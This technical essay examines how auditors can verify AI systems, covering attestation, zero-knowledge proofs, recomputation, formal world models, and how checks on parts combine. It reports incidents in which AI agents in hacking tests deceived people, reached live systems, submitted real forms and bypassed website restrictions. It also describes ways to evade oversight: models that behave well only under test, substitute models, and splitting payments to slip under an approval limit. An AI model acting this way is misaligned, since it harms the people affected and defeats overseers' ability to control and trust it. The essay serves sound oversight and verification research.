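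The researchers compressed the model to four bits per weight to save memory. An enclave can perform the compression and sign a report linking the two files. They suggest that a developer could then serve the full model and rely on the audit of the compressed one, but this would weaken the identity claim considerably. In their tests, the compressed model scored 51.4 per cent on a general knowledge benchmark and the uncompressed one scored 58.9 per cent, although the two runs also differed in how much text the model could process at once. An auditor who wants to establish the identity claim should insist that the developer test and serve the same file.

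The signed hash also covers only what the hardware measured. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) considers gaps in measurement perhaps the most likely way for such a system to fail. If the setting that turns off a safety filter is outside the measured software, the developer can change it without changing the hash. The security firm Trail of Bits heavily emphasized such gaps in its audit of WhatsApp's design for private AI.

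### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof takes the chip maker out of the trusted computing base. The developer first publishes a commitment to the weights, a short number that fixes them without revealing them. With each reply, the developer then proves a statement of this form:

*I know weights w that match the commitment c, and running this model design with w on the input x gives the output y.*

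The model's design usually has to be public, but the weights stay secret. In *NanoZK* (2026), the input is secret too. The person checking the proof sees the commitment, the output and a hash of each layer's result. They compare the commitment with the model's announced identity and verify a separate proof for each layer.

Neural networks mostly multiply and add, so these proofs have to establish the values of very long sums. Many of them use the sumcheck protocol, which verifies a sum of 2^*n* terms in *n* short rounds. Give each term an address of *n* bits, and let *g* be a polynomial of low degree that produces the term at each address. The prover claims that

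Σ *g*(*b*₁, …, *b*ₙ) = *v*, summed over all addresses.

In the first round, the prover replaces *b*₁ with a variable *X*, adds up the terms over all values of the other bits, and sends the polynomial *s*(*X*). The verifier checks that *s*(0) + *s*(1) = *v*, then picks a random number *r*. The prover must then show that the sum with *b*₁ = *r* equals *s*(*r*).

If *v* is false, the prover can pass the first check only by sending a wrong polynomial. A wrong polynomial of degree *d* agrees with the right one at no more than *d* points, and *r* may be drawn from a set of about 2^256 numbers. The prover is therefore almost certain to be left with another false claim, this time about a sum with half as many terms. After 20 rounds, a sum of a million terms is reduced to a single value, which the verifier can check against the commitments.

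Verifying a proof takes between milliseconds and a few seconds, but producing one takes much longer. The prover has to repeat the computation in exact arithmetic, often on very large numbers, and account for every intermediate value. Xia and colleagues report that a system called zkLLM needs 803 seconds on one GPU to prove that a model with 13 billion weights processed 2,048 tokens. The same GPU can process those tokens in well under a second, so the proof takes more than a thousand times as long as running the model.

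In August 2026, the company Attestable reported generating proofs at 53 tokens per second on one newer GPU for Google's Gemma 4, which has 31 billion weights. That is about 20 times zkLLM's speed, on a model more than twice as large. By 12 August, according to noze, the company had not named its proof system or published the total proving time and memory. Auditors would need to know the proof system to judge whether a false proof could pass, and they would need the time and memory figures to compare the resources used for proving with those used for running the model.

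Xia and colleagues also describe an attack in which a provider keeps a large model's design but chooses weights that reduce the computation to that of a much smaller model. The proof is still valid, so the attack would fool a customer who checks only the design, but not one who compares the commitment with the weights that auditors tested. Current provers also convert the model to whole numbers or a similar format first, so if the provider serves customers the original version, the proof concerns a slightly different computation.

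### Checking a sample

Auditors can rely on proofs for a sample of replies. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, considers a fleet of 200,000 GPUs that handles 17 billion requests a day. If 100 of those GPUs only produced proofs, at zkLLM's speed, they could check about 11,000 requests a day. If no proof failed that day, auditors could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 0.028 per cent of requests had broken the rules.

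This is the same 3/*n* rule that limits ordinary tests, but the sample is better because it comes from real use and the provider has to commit to its records before learning which requests the auditor will choose. Still, 0.028 per cent of 17 billion requests is nearly 5 million. Sampling would catch a provider that routinely served a cheaper model but would almost certainly miss one that swapped the model for a single customer.

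The provider can also make each check much faster by proving less. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to all the values in a computation and reveals only those along one path through the network. For a model with 7 billion weights, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, while a full zkLLM proof took 388 seconds. Revealing a single path gives much weaker evidence than a full proof and exposes some of the weights.

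### Running the computation again

An auditor could also run the same model on the same input and compare the replies. Models generate each token partly at random, so the provider must record the seed, the number that determines the random choices. The replies may differ even with the same seed.

As *LLM-42* (2026) explains, the cause is that computers round their results, so the order of additions matters. In common 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the first sum rounds back to 100,000,000, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. A GPU may add numbers in a different order depending on how many other requests it is handling. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are nearly tied, and everything after that token may change too.

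Researchers have found several ways to cope:

- **Fix the order.** LLM-42 generates tokens at full speed, then reprocesses them in batches of a fixed shape, so that the additions always happen in the same order. It releases only the tokens that this second pass confirms.
- **Allow for small differences.** *DiFR* (2025) gives a trusted copy of the model the same seed and measures how far the provider's tokens diverge from the copy's predictions. With 300 tokens, it could distinguish a correct model from one compressed to four bits almost perfectly.
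- **Record what determines the order.** Cankaya wants providers to log the type of hardware, the exact weights, the software versions, how they divided the work among chips, and how many requests they processed together. Only the last of these changes from moment to moment. Cankaya has used such information to reproduce the exact arithmetic of a model with 4 billion weights.

Checking a reply is faster than generating it because an auditor who already has the full text can check every position in a single pass. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes this method and explains why even a few mismatches matter. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, each unexplained token could carry log₂(100,000), or about 17 bits, of stolen data.

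Recomputation is not strictly a local check, because larger models take more computation to rerun. But like an audit of paper ballots, it can reveal an error regardless of what the provider's software did. The auditor needs a trusted computer and a copy of the weights, which few developers will hand over.

### A data centre that neither side trusts

Cankaya's design addresses the hardest form of this problem, in which two rival states have agreed to limit AI and each distrusts the other's chips. It applies the idea of a small trusted base to a whole data centre.

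Devices on the network cables hash everything that enters or leaves a group of AI machines. The devices have fixed logic and run no software that an attacker could change. The other state receives only the hashes, and the data centre's owner keeps the data. Later, the other state picks some hashes at random. The owner must then supply the matching data to a sealed group of computers inside the data centre, which rerun the computation.

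Rerunning the computation requires fast AI chips, which are too complex for either side to trust fully. Cankaya therefore divides the work between two machines. A minimal trusted machine, the instructor, sends the inputs to a fast untrusted one, the executor, and compares the result with the output the owner claimed. The executor never receives the claimed output, so it can't pass by copying. An executor that secretly held a substitute model might still produce a match, which is a good reason for the design's requirement that each side supply its own executor.

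At least three such pairs check each other's results: one that the owner trusts, one that the other state trusts, and one from a third party. Nothing leaves the sealed group unless the pairs agree. The only parts that both states have to trust are simple optical ones, such as a splitter that copies a light signal, which inspectors can examine under a microscope. A prototype called TrustGuard set a precedent by using a small checker, with a hardware description of only 3,543 lines, to repeat the arithmetic of a much more complex processor before releasing any output.

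The design is a working draft, and nobody has built some of its parts, such as a fixed-logic version of the device that removes hidden signals from network traffic. It also shifts much of the trust from chips to guards, cables and inspections. States have experience with these, but maintaining them at hundreds of sites is expensive.

Physical sensors can add independent evidence. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes early work on classifying AI chips' activity by the power they use. Power readings are too coarse to identify a particular model, but they might show that a data centre is training a model when its owner claims only to be answering customers. Even a small amount of hidden activity could matter. Gloria Z calculates that 1 per cent of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs could perform 10^24 operations in about 100 days, enough to reach the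 strict limit in one proposed treaty.

### Checking the identity claim

For the invoice agent, attestation is the practical choice today. Suppose that in March the auditors publish a signed report with the hash of the weights and the test results. In June, an auditor asks the machine that now serves the company for a new report and checks that:

- the signature leads back to the chip maker's certificate, and the firmware has no known flaws
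- the report includes a random number that the auditor has just sent, so it can't be an old report
- the software's hash matches a program that the auditor can build from the published source code
- the hash of the weights is the same as in March.

The auditor can automate all of this, but still has to assume that the chip maker has protected its keys, that nobody has tampered with the chip, and that the measured software works correctly.

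The auditors tested more than the weights in March. If the developer changes the model's standing instructions, the same weights may behave quite differently. The measured software should therefore include those instructions, the tool descriptions and the rest of the harness, except for the approved list, which changes with the company's suppliers.

Gloria Z also points out that the operator of an attested machine can start a second machine with a different model. The developer could show the auditor the attested machine and send the company's email to the other. The company can close this gap for payments by running the payment gate itself and having the gate refuse any request without a valid signed statement for the March model. An auditor can read that rule along with the rest of the gate. The evening note needs a similar check before it reaches the finance manager.

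### A perfectly attested model can be unsafe

A model that lied in every evening note would pass all these checks, as long as it was the model the auditors had tested. In the prototype of Schnabl and colleagues, the enclave certified results for a model that produced toxic text in 2.4 per cent of cases on one benchmark. The signature shows that the figure is genuine, but not that it is acceptable or that the test was a good one. A model that recognises tests may behave well for the auditors and misbehave in use, and its hash will be the same in both cases.

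The identity claim does, however, help the company tell when it can keep relying on other evidence and when that evidence needs review. As long as the hashes match, the company knows the March findings concern the system it is using. If a hash changes, the harness can stop the agent until somebody decides which findings still apply.

### Chip makers, physical attacks and very large models

Attestation replaces trust in the developer with trust in a chip maker. Gloria Z warns that anyone with access to the maker's signing keys could produce valid reports for any software without having the chip. A company that buys an invoice agent may reasonably accept this risk, but a government may not if a rival country's companies make the chips. Inspecting the chips would not rule out tampering, because researchers have built flaws into chips without changing the visible layout.

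Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the audit on hardware from several makers, so that people can choose which signature to trust. This makes the results harder to forge, but it also makes the weights and test questions easier to steal, because a flaw in any one maker's enclave could expose them.

Physical attacks are a serious weakness because the party under audit often controls the machine. According to noze, Nvidia explicitly says that the enclave mode of its H100 chip does not protect against "sophisticated physical attacks." Gloria Z thinks a state could extract keys relatively easily by intercepting signals between a processor and its memory. Locked cages and cameras are probably enough against a dishonest employee, but the guards and inspections in Cankaya's design seem necessary against a state that owns the building.

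Very large models don't fit on one chip. A model with two terabytes of weights needs at least 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and the chain of attestation has to cover every chip and the connections between them. FAR.AI judged in a May 2026 report that current systems were typically unsuitable for running the most powerful models at scale. Zero-knowledge proofs also take more computation for larger models. Cankaya estimates that a model 100 times as large would need only ten times as much computation per proof, but this extrapolates from models with at most 13 billion weights.

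### What developers have delivered

Anthropic committed to building a prototype of "provable inference", a way to sign a model's outputs so that others can attribute them to a specific set of weights. Its safety roadmap set a target of September 2026. On 19 October, Anthropic reported that the prototype was checking on production systems that outputs came from particular weights. The company had also begun signing all its internal token traffic, which had already exposed one rare, harmless error.

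This is progress, because the system works at the scale of a leading developer. But the update doesn't describe any way for outsiders to check the signatures. So far, the system helps Anthropic detect tampering by intruders or its own staff but does little to help an auditor check Anthropic. The company now calls the work "inference verification" because it believes several methods could provide the assurance it wants.

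Other companies already let outsiders verify attestations, though for a different purpose. Apple, Google and WhatsApp run AI services in enclaves, and Gloria Z describes how a user's software checks the enclave's signed report before sending any data. These services are meant to prove that the company can't read what its users write. An auditor could use the same process to identify the model, provided the signed report covered the weights and the company published the hash of the version that auditors had tested.

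## Can the harms that matter be specified?

Attestation can tie a safety claim to the system now in use, but the claim may still cover the wrong harm. The specification gap is the difference between what a rule forbids and what people wanted it to prevent. The gap is small for harms that people can state as a rule about the agent's actions, and much larger for harms that depend on what a message means or on what happens weeks after somebody reads it.

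### Three groups of harm

Harms that consist of a single action are the easiest to specify. The payee rule forbids any payment to an unlisted account, regardless of what happened earlier, so the gate only has to check the request against the list. The auditor reads the gate, checks its surroundings, and confirms that the rule isn't empty, unlike one of Moon and Varshney's rules.

Other harms appear only in a history of actions. Suppose an agent may reveal the total pay of any group of five or more employees. Somebody asks for the total for a team of ten and gets €500,000, then asks for the same team without Ann and gets €452,000. Both answers obey the rule, but together they reveal that Ann earns €48,000. To prevent this, the gate has to keep a record of its past answers. The auditor must also check that the record is complete, that the agent can't alter it, and that two copies of the gate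 can't keep separate records.

Secrecy is the hardest rule of this kind. An auditor can tell from a bank statement that an agent exceeded a spending limit, but cannot tell from the log of a single run that an email depended on a secret bank balance. That would require knowing what the agent would have written if the balance had been different. Systems such as LLMbda therefore track secret values, and the auditor needs good evidence that the tracking has no gaps.

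The third group consists of harms that depend on content or consequences, such as deception, bad advice and help with a weapon. The same explanation of how a pesticide poisons people can help a doctor or a murderer. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) discusses the claim that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world that appear in neither the question nor the answer. The developer could claim instead that the chatbot never gives advice it believes to be harmful, but auditors would then need a reliable way to extract its beliefs. People also disagree about which borderline cases count as harm.

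To check a claim in this group, an auditor needs either a model of the people and things that the output affects, or a judge, human or machine, that decides whether each output is acceptable. An auditor who relies on a judge has to measure how often the judge is wrong, which brings back all the difficulties of testing.

### Replacing a vague rule with a blunt one

Developers can sometimes avoid the third group by choosing a different rule. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) consider the part of a self-driving car that recognises pedestrians. Nobody knows how to specify precisely what a pedestrian looks like. But it is easy to specify that the moving car must keep a minimum distance from every object, and this rule doesn't mention recognition. Seshia and colleagues recommend specifying the behaviour of the whole system and leaving the learned component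 without an exact specification.

The payee rule works in the same way. Nobody can specify "the model is never fooled by a fraudulent email", but the company mostly cares about where its money goes, and the gate can control that. The car's rule is harder to audit because the software must rely on sensors to measure the distance to an object, whereas the gate checks the same account number that the bank will use.

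Blunt rules forbid some harmless actions, such as paying an honest supplier who isn't yet on an approved list, and permit some harmful ones. For example, a machine that makes DNA to order could refuse every sequence on a list of known pathogens. An auditor could check that rule, but it would not cover a dangerous sequence that nobody has listed.

A blunt rule also gets weaker when the system has a reason to work around it. Suppose the finance manager must approve only payments above €1,000, because smaller ones have rarely caused trouble. If the developer trains the agent to finish its work with few delays, the agent may learn to split a €4,200 payment into five of €840. A payment's small size was a good sign of safety only while nobody was deliberately keeping payments under the limit. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that because of this problem, known as Goodhart's law, a specification may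 have to be very accurate if the system is good at planning.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose to make claims about consequences checkable by describing the relevant part of the world mathematically. They call the approach guaranteed safe AI. Let π be the AI's policy, meaning the way it chooses actions given everything it has seen and done so far. The approach adds three components:

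- **A world model, *m*,** takes the current state of the world and an action, and gives the possible results with their probabilities.
- **A safety specification, φ,** assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each combination of policy and world model. The number might be the probability that somebody comes to harm.
- **A verifier** calculates φ(π, *m*), or proves a limit on it.

The system qualifies if the result falls within a range society has decided to accept, for example φ(π, *m*) ≤ 0.001. The strongest guarantee is a proof that the system never violates the specification. A proven upper limit on the probability of a violation is weaker. If neither is possible, Dalrymple and colleagues would accept an estimate that gets closer to a true limit as the verifier is given more computing time.

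Suppose the specification requires the invoice agent's chance of paying any invoice twice in a year to be below one in a thousand. The world model then has to include how long the bank takes to confirm a payment. If the modeller knows only that this takes between one second and ten minutes, the model can allow every delay in that range without giving any of them a probability. The verifier has to check them all, finds that an agent that retries after one minute may pay twice, and refuses the certificate. But if the modeller had looked only at data from the middle of the month and written "at most thirty seconds", the verifier would have approved the same agent, and the company would have paid twice when the bank was slow.

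Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a general definition of harm based on cause and effect. An event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and a different event would have led to a better outcome. For example, an evening note might present a fraudster's account as a supplier's new one. The default is that the supplier receives the €4,200. Because of the note, the manager adds the fraudster's account to the list and the money goes there. A note that called the change unconfirmed would have led the manager to phone the supplier, so the first note caused harm. The definition is precise, but to apply it the verifier needs to know what the manager would have done after reading a different note.

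### Auditing the world model instead of the AI

The approach doesn't depend on how developers built the AI or whether anyone can interpret it. The auditor reads the specification and the world model, and a small program checks the proof. As with the payment gate, the auditor need not read more when the developer installs a larger AI model. The amount of reading grows with the part of the world that the claim is about, which for double payments is mainly the bank's timing. For a system that gives medical advice, one of the paper's examples, it is the human body and the environmental causes of disease, so the auditor would have to understand physiology as well as programming.

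Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. The lowest rank is for systems with no explicit model, whose assumptions about the world are hidden in the training data. The highest is for claims that hold in every possible world and so need no model. The payee claim comes close to the top rank because it holds whatever the emails contain and whatever the suppliers do. But it is narrow. A developer who wants to claim more has to assume more about the world, and the auditor has to check those assumptions.

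Checking a world model may still be easier than checking an AI. For example, the rules of chess fit in a few pages, but nobody can write down in full how a strong chess program chooses its moves. Developers could also reuse one world model for many AI systems, and because its assumptions would be written down, regulators or the public could challenge them.

The guarantee gets weaker over time if the model is imperfect. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple case. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the proof covers *n* steps, the specification holds in the real world with probability at least

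(1 − ε)^*n*.

Suppose ε is one in 10,000 and the agent takes 1,000 steps a day. The guaranteed probability falls to about 90 per cent after one day and 5 per cent after thirty. The true probability may be much higher, since most errors in the model will do no harm, but the proof does not show that it is. The paper proposes approving a system for a limited period, watching for signs that the model is wrong, and keeping a trustworthy backup ready to take over.

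People are the hardest part of the world to model, and Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and readable. They suggest leaving people's choices open and having the verifier consider every choice, as it did with the bank's delays. This works when the claim should hold whatever people do. It doesn't help with the honesty claim, because a manager who might do anything might add a fraudster's account even after reading an honest note. To show that notes don't mislead, the world model has to describe how notes change what the manager believes.

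### Objections and replies

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. The Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021 with software that engineers had checked with formal verification. Their guarantee covered bugs in the code, but not a faulty transistor or the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50 to 40 per cent.

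Dickson also thinks that the threats people worry about most are too complex to model. Predicting exactly how a new virus affects people would require simulating the virus in a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even with a good model, researchers would need detailed measurements of the body as a starting point. Misinformation is also hard to model because a chatbot's developer can't know who will read a reply, and a genuine photograph can mislead when shown out of context.

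*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by FAR.AI, makes a similar point about biology, arguing that the proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress. The speaker welcomes verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety.

A commenter on Dickson's essay objected that it attacks a stronger claim than Dalrymple and colleagues make. One of their examples is machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which requires a list of pathogens, not a simulated body. The commenter is right about that example, but Dickson's objection applies fully to another in the same paper, an AI that keeps the risk of harmful uses of any given sequence below a set limit. The disagreement is largely about which of these two claims society needs. A list is enough if most of the danger comes from known pathogens.

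The paper also answers the general objection that the world is too complex to model. It argues that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model only makes them explicit. This is right, and it is a good reason to write the assumptions down, though writing them down doesn't make them true. The paper adds that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, the world must be predictable enough to model. That argument is weaker, because a dangerous AI only needs to predict the results of one plan that works, while a safety proof has to cover every plan the AI might try.

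*Provably Safe AI*, another FAR.AI talk, proposes extracting the algorithm that a network has learned, rewriting it as ordinary code and proving the code correct. Its example is a network that learned to add numbers, a task with an exact specification. The talk also proposes that the law forbid artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, as it forbids selling drugs without them. But the bounds for drugs come from clinical trials, so the comparison supports measured failure rates at least as much as it supports proofs.

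Dickson objected that AI would help with proofs but contribute much less to modelling and specification until it was too late. Proofs have since become easy to produce, as the xv6 project showed, so specifications and models are now the main difficulty. Dickson also pointed out that a customer can't tell whether a proof describes the machine in front of them. Attestation partly solves this for software, but it can't show that the pumps and valves of a DNA synthesiser match the ones in the proof.

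### The UK programme

The main attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) and led at first by Dalrymple. Its original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Success was meant to build consensus for deploying powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

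In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have given £18 million to a team developing specialised AI. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have the necessary abilities anyway. The money went to tools for writing and checking mathematical models, specifications and proofs. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall, a program that controls what network traffic can pass.

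Nora Ammann has since taken over the programme. In its revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), she acknowledges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity, and is due to end in 2027. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page, it is funding teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, in eight-week cycles, while a separate team attacks the results. Dalrymple has moved further from the original plan. *Alignment with Awakening*, a Cognitive Revolution interview, describes a turn towards moral realism (the view that there are moral facts) as a path to well-behaved AI.

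ARIA said it changed course because progress was fast and politics was slow, so the change doesn't show that the original idea was unworkable. But it means nobody has yet tested the idea on the hardest harms. Secure software mostly needs rules about actions and histories, which engineers already know how to write. Ammann still hopes to extend the methods to fields such as epidemiology and climate science. She suggests that verification in those fields may have to aim to show that a model is consistent rather than correct.

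Dickson could accept Ammann's further point that as AI takes over the work of finding proofs, trust depends more on the specifications and assumptions, so people have to examine those carefully. The programme is therefore funding ways to show reviewers hidden assumptions and unexpected cases. It also funds work on how to decide whose preferences a specification should reflect, since setting a limit on acceptable risk is a political choice as well as a technical one.

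### The July 2026 test

We can apply this question to two incidents from 2026 by asking whether, in each case, an auditor could have read a rule beforehand that would have prevented the harm.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes the hacking test in which Claude Mythos 5 acted against real people. The institute conducted 122 runs across seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by an OpenAI model. The worst actions involved deceiving people, which belongs to the third group. Nobody could have written a precise rule against deception for the test software to apply.

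A much simpler rule, blocking all outside connections, would have been enough. All 19 actions took place on the live internet, which the agents had so that they could download tools. Staff could have copied a collection of tools into the test environment instead. An auditor could have confirmed the block by reading the network settings and trying to reach an outside address. Allowing only certain websites would not have been strict enough if the list included GitHub, where developers share code, because agents could have posted there as well as downloaded.

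The institute already used detailed network controls in its other evaluations. It had left internet access open in this one to match the conditions a capable human attacker would have, and had not reconsidered the risk as models improved. Blocking access would have made the test less realistic, and a blocked agent might have tried to break out of the test environment. No agent did so in July, but agents had less reason to with the internet open.

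Some of Anthropic's own tests went wrong for a different reason. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents, announced in July, in which Claude models got into real computer systems during hacking tests. Testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but an outside partner had misconfigured the environment and left the connection open. The rule against internet access was fine, but nothing enforced it. Anthropic later had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts for similar cases, and the review found the same problem in four incidents, all in tests built by that partner. Checking the connection before the first run would have taken far less work than the review.

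### Forms on real websites

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had also submitted real forms and worked around websites' restrictions, both in tests and during the company's internal use, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (IANS, 2026) reports that some of the sites belonged to the US government. The White House responded by directing AI companies to secure their systems.

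The answer for the tests is the same as for UK AISI. An agent that can see only saved copies of websites can't submit anything to the real ones. Anthropic adopted a rule of this kind after the event, when it cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

Internal use is harder because an agent may need the live web to do its job. A rule against submitting forms would block most search boxes, which are also forms. The developer could allow searches and require a person to approve every other form, or list the sites where the agent may submit forms. An auditor could read either rule, and either would have prevented many unwanted submissions, provided that people read what they approve.

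"Never work around a site's restrictions" is vaguer, since a site's restrictions may appear in a long page of legal terms. A rule over histories could cover part of it. Once a site refuses a request, the harness could block further requests to that site until a person agrees. This would stop an agent that tries another route after a refusal, but not one that ignores a written notice. It would also interrupt the agent whenever a site refused a request because of an ordinary fault.

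Both incidents therefore support the view that developers should put safety claims in the software around the model. A short rule would have prevented the harm in the tests, and a few rules would have prevented much of the harm in internal use. The obstacle was that nobody had required such rules or checked that they were in force. However, these agents had more access than their tasks needed, which is the kind of problem that a boundary rule solves.

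### Counting incidents by group

Two incidents are too few to settle the question, and the right rule is easy to think of afterwards. A fairer test would use a large collection of serious incidents. For each one, auditors who knew nothing of the incident would read a description of the system as it was beforehand and write the rules they would demand. Researchers would then record whether those rules would have blocked the harm, and how much ordinary work they would also have blocked. If the rules stopped most of the incidents while blocking little ordinary work, the case for checking boundaries would be very strong. If the rules failed to stop most of them, auditors would have to put more effort into studying models and testing whole systems.

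Public records could provide some of the cases. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects reports of AI incidents. Its entry on the wrongly configured tests, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), explains why the event counts as an incident or hazard. Researchers would still have to work out for each entry whether a readable rule could have prevented the harm.

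A simple count would also be biased, because people notice some harms much more often than others. UK AISI discovered its incident when security staff saw unusual network traffic. A misleading evening note produces no such signal, and a manager who believes the note has no reason to report it. Suppose a database holds 80 incidents that boundary rules could have stopped and 20 that depended on content. If people detect 80 per cent of the first kind but only 5 per cent of the second, the true numbers are 100 and 400. Incidents that depended on content would then make up four-fifths of the total but only a fifth of the records.

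Researchers could estimate the detection rates by planting false statements in some of an agent's reports, with the company's consent, and counting how many the staff noticed. They would also have to weight incidents by severity, since one reply that helped somebody build a weapon could do more damage than thousands of unwanted forms.

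## Do checks of parts add up to a claim about the whole?

Suppose auditors have found a precise rule for each part of the invoice agent and confirmed that every part obeys its rule. The company still needs to know what the rules guarantee together. Leveson's reactor released its contents although every part had worked as its designers specified, so auditors can't conclude that the whole agent is safe just because each part passed. Computer scientists have worked out the conditions under which results about parts combine into a result about the whole, and AI agents meet some of these conditions much more easily than others.

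### The assume-guarantee rule

A payment gate that checks each account against an approved list gives no protection if a fraudster can edit the list. In *Conjoining Specifications*, Abadi and Lamport (1995) describe such a component with an assumption about its surroundings and a guarantee that holds as long as the assumption does. An auditor can check each component separately, then use one component's guarantee to establish another's assumption.

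Write ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩ for "in any surroundings that satisfy A, component M ensures P". The basic rule, which *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) sets out, is:

*if ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩ and ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩, then ⟨true⟩ M₁ ‖ M₂ ⟨P⟩.*

Here "true" means that there is no assumption, and M₁ ‖ M₂ means the two components running together.

For the invoice agent, M₁ is the payment gate and M₂ is a list keeper, the only program that can change the list of approved accounts. P is the claim that every payment goes to an account that two employees have signed for. A is the claim that every account on the list has two valid signatures.

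1. The auditor reads the gate and confirms that it pays only listed accounts. If A holds, P follows.
2. The auditor reads the list keeper and confirms that it adds an account only after checking two signatures, whatever requests it receives. This establishes A.
3. By the rule, P holds for the two together, whichever model sends the requests.

If the developer rewrites the list keeper, the auditor repeats only step 2. This saves work only if A is much shorter than the list keeper's code. An auditor could always take A to be a complete description of M₂, but that would save no work.

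Assumptions about timing are easy to leave out. In one of Abadi and Lamport's examples, two processes find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, and whichever holds the larger number subtracts the smaller one from it. If an engineer splits this into two steps, reading the other number and then subtracting it, the result is right only if the other number stays the same in between. It does, because the process with the smaller number waits. In contrast, either of the two copies of the payment gate could make a payment after the other had read the total, so together they exceeded the monthly limit.

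### Circular assumptions

Components often depend on each other. Suppose one process guarantees M₁ as long as M₂ holds, and another guarantees M₂ as long as M₁ holds. Abadi and Plotkin (1992) point out in *A Logical View of Composition* that concluding from this that both hold is circular and not valid in general.

Abadi and Lamport show the difficulty with two variables, *c* and *d*, that both start at 0. One process repeatedly copies *d* into *c*, and the other repeatedly copies *c* into *d*. Each process guarantees that its own variable stays at 0, assuming the other does. Both variables stay at 0 forever, because for either to change, one process would first have to break its guarantee while its assumption still held.

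The argument about which process fails first doesn't apply if we replace "is always 0" with "eventually becomes 1". Each process will set its variable to 1 if the other variable becomes 1, so both guarantees are true, but neither variable ever changes. There is no moment at which either process breaks its guarantee. The invoice agent would have the same problem if the gate waited for the ledger to record a payment and the ledger waited for the gate to send it. Both would meet their specifications, but no supplier would be paid.

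Circular reasoning can be sound for claims that something never happens, if each guarantee concerns a separate process and lasts until after the other has failed. Most safety claims are of this kind, which is fairly good news for auditors. Circular reasoning is much riskier with looser claims. For example, a developer might argue that a model writes honest reasoning because a monitor reads it, and that the monitor is reliable because the reasoning is honest. Both claims describe tendencies, so neither has a clear first failure, and an auditor should ask for evidence for one claim that doesn't rely on the other.

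### Two secure parts that leak together

Secrecy guarantees are harder to combine. *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (McCullough, 1988) shows that two systems can each have a noninterference property while their combination lacks it. A later report that McCullough co-wrote, *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996), gives a small example.

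Machine A counts the secret messages it sends and receives. At some point it publishes the word "stop", followed by "odd" or "even" according to its count. An outsider who sees "odd" learns nothing about the secret messages A received, because A may also have sent any number of its own. Machine B works the same way, except that it receives "stop" instead of publishing it.

An engineer now connects the machines, so that each receives the secret messages the other sends and A's "stop" goes to B. Both machines count every message between them:

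| Messages between A and B | Secret messages from outside | A publishes | B publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | none | odd | odd |
| 4 | none | even | even |
| 3 | one, to A | even | odd |
| 4 | one, to B | even | odd |

If the two published words differ, the outsider knows that somebody sent a secret message from outside. When A was alone, it could hide the effect of a secret input by sending one more message. Once the machines are connected, that extra message changes both counts, so it no longer hides the effect.

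*A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) describes a stricter property, restrictiveness, that still holds when systems that have it are connected. It requires, roughly, that a secret input never changes how the system responds to later public inputs. Machine B doesn't meet this requirement, because a secret message that arrives just before "stop" changes the word B publishes.

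Other researchers found that whether a property still holds after parts are combined can depend on the direction of communication between them. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995), in *The composability of non-interference*, proved that noninterference still holds when there is no feedback, and gave a method for preserving it when there is. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets Closed Under Selective Interleaving Functions*, compared several definitions and found that most are better preserved by one-way connections than by two-way ones. Separability, which keeps secret and public activity apart much as Rushby's separation kernel does, is an exception because it is preserved by both.

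The theory also allows for programs that nobody has verified. Brackin and colleagues give each such program a secrecy level and let it receive data only from that level or below and send data only to that level or above. If every other component is restrictive, the whole system is too, even if the unverified programs, which could include a language model, are malicious.

However, these definitions cover only which outputs are possible, so a system can pass even if a secret makes one output far more likely than another. For language models, this is a good reason to prefer theorems about probabilities, such as the one for LLMbda.

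### Properties that no single run can violate

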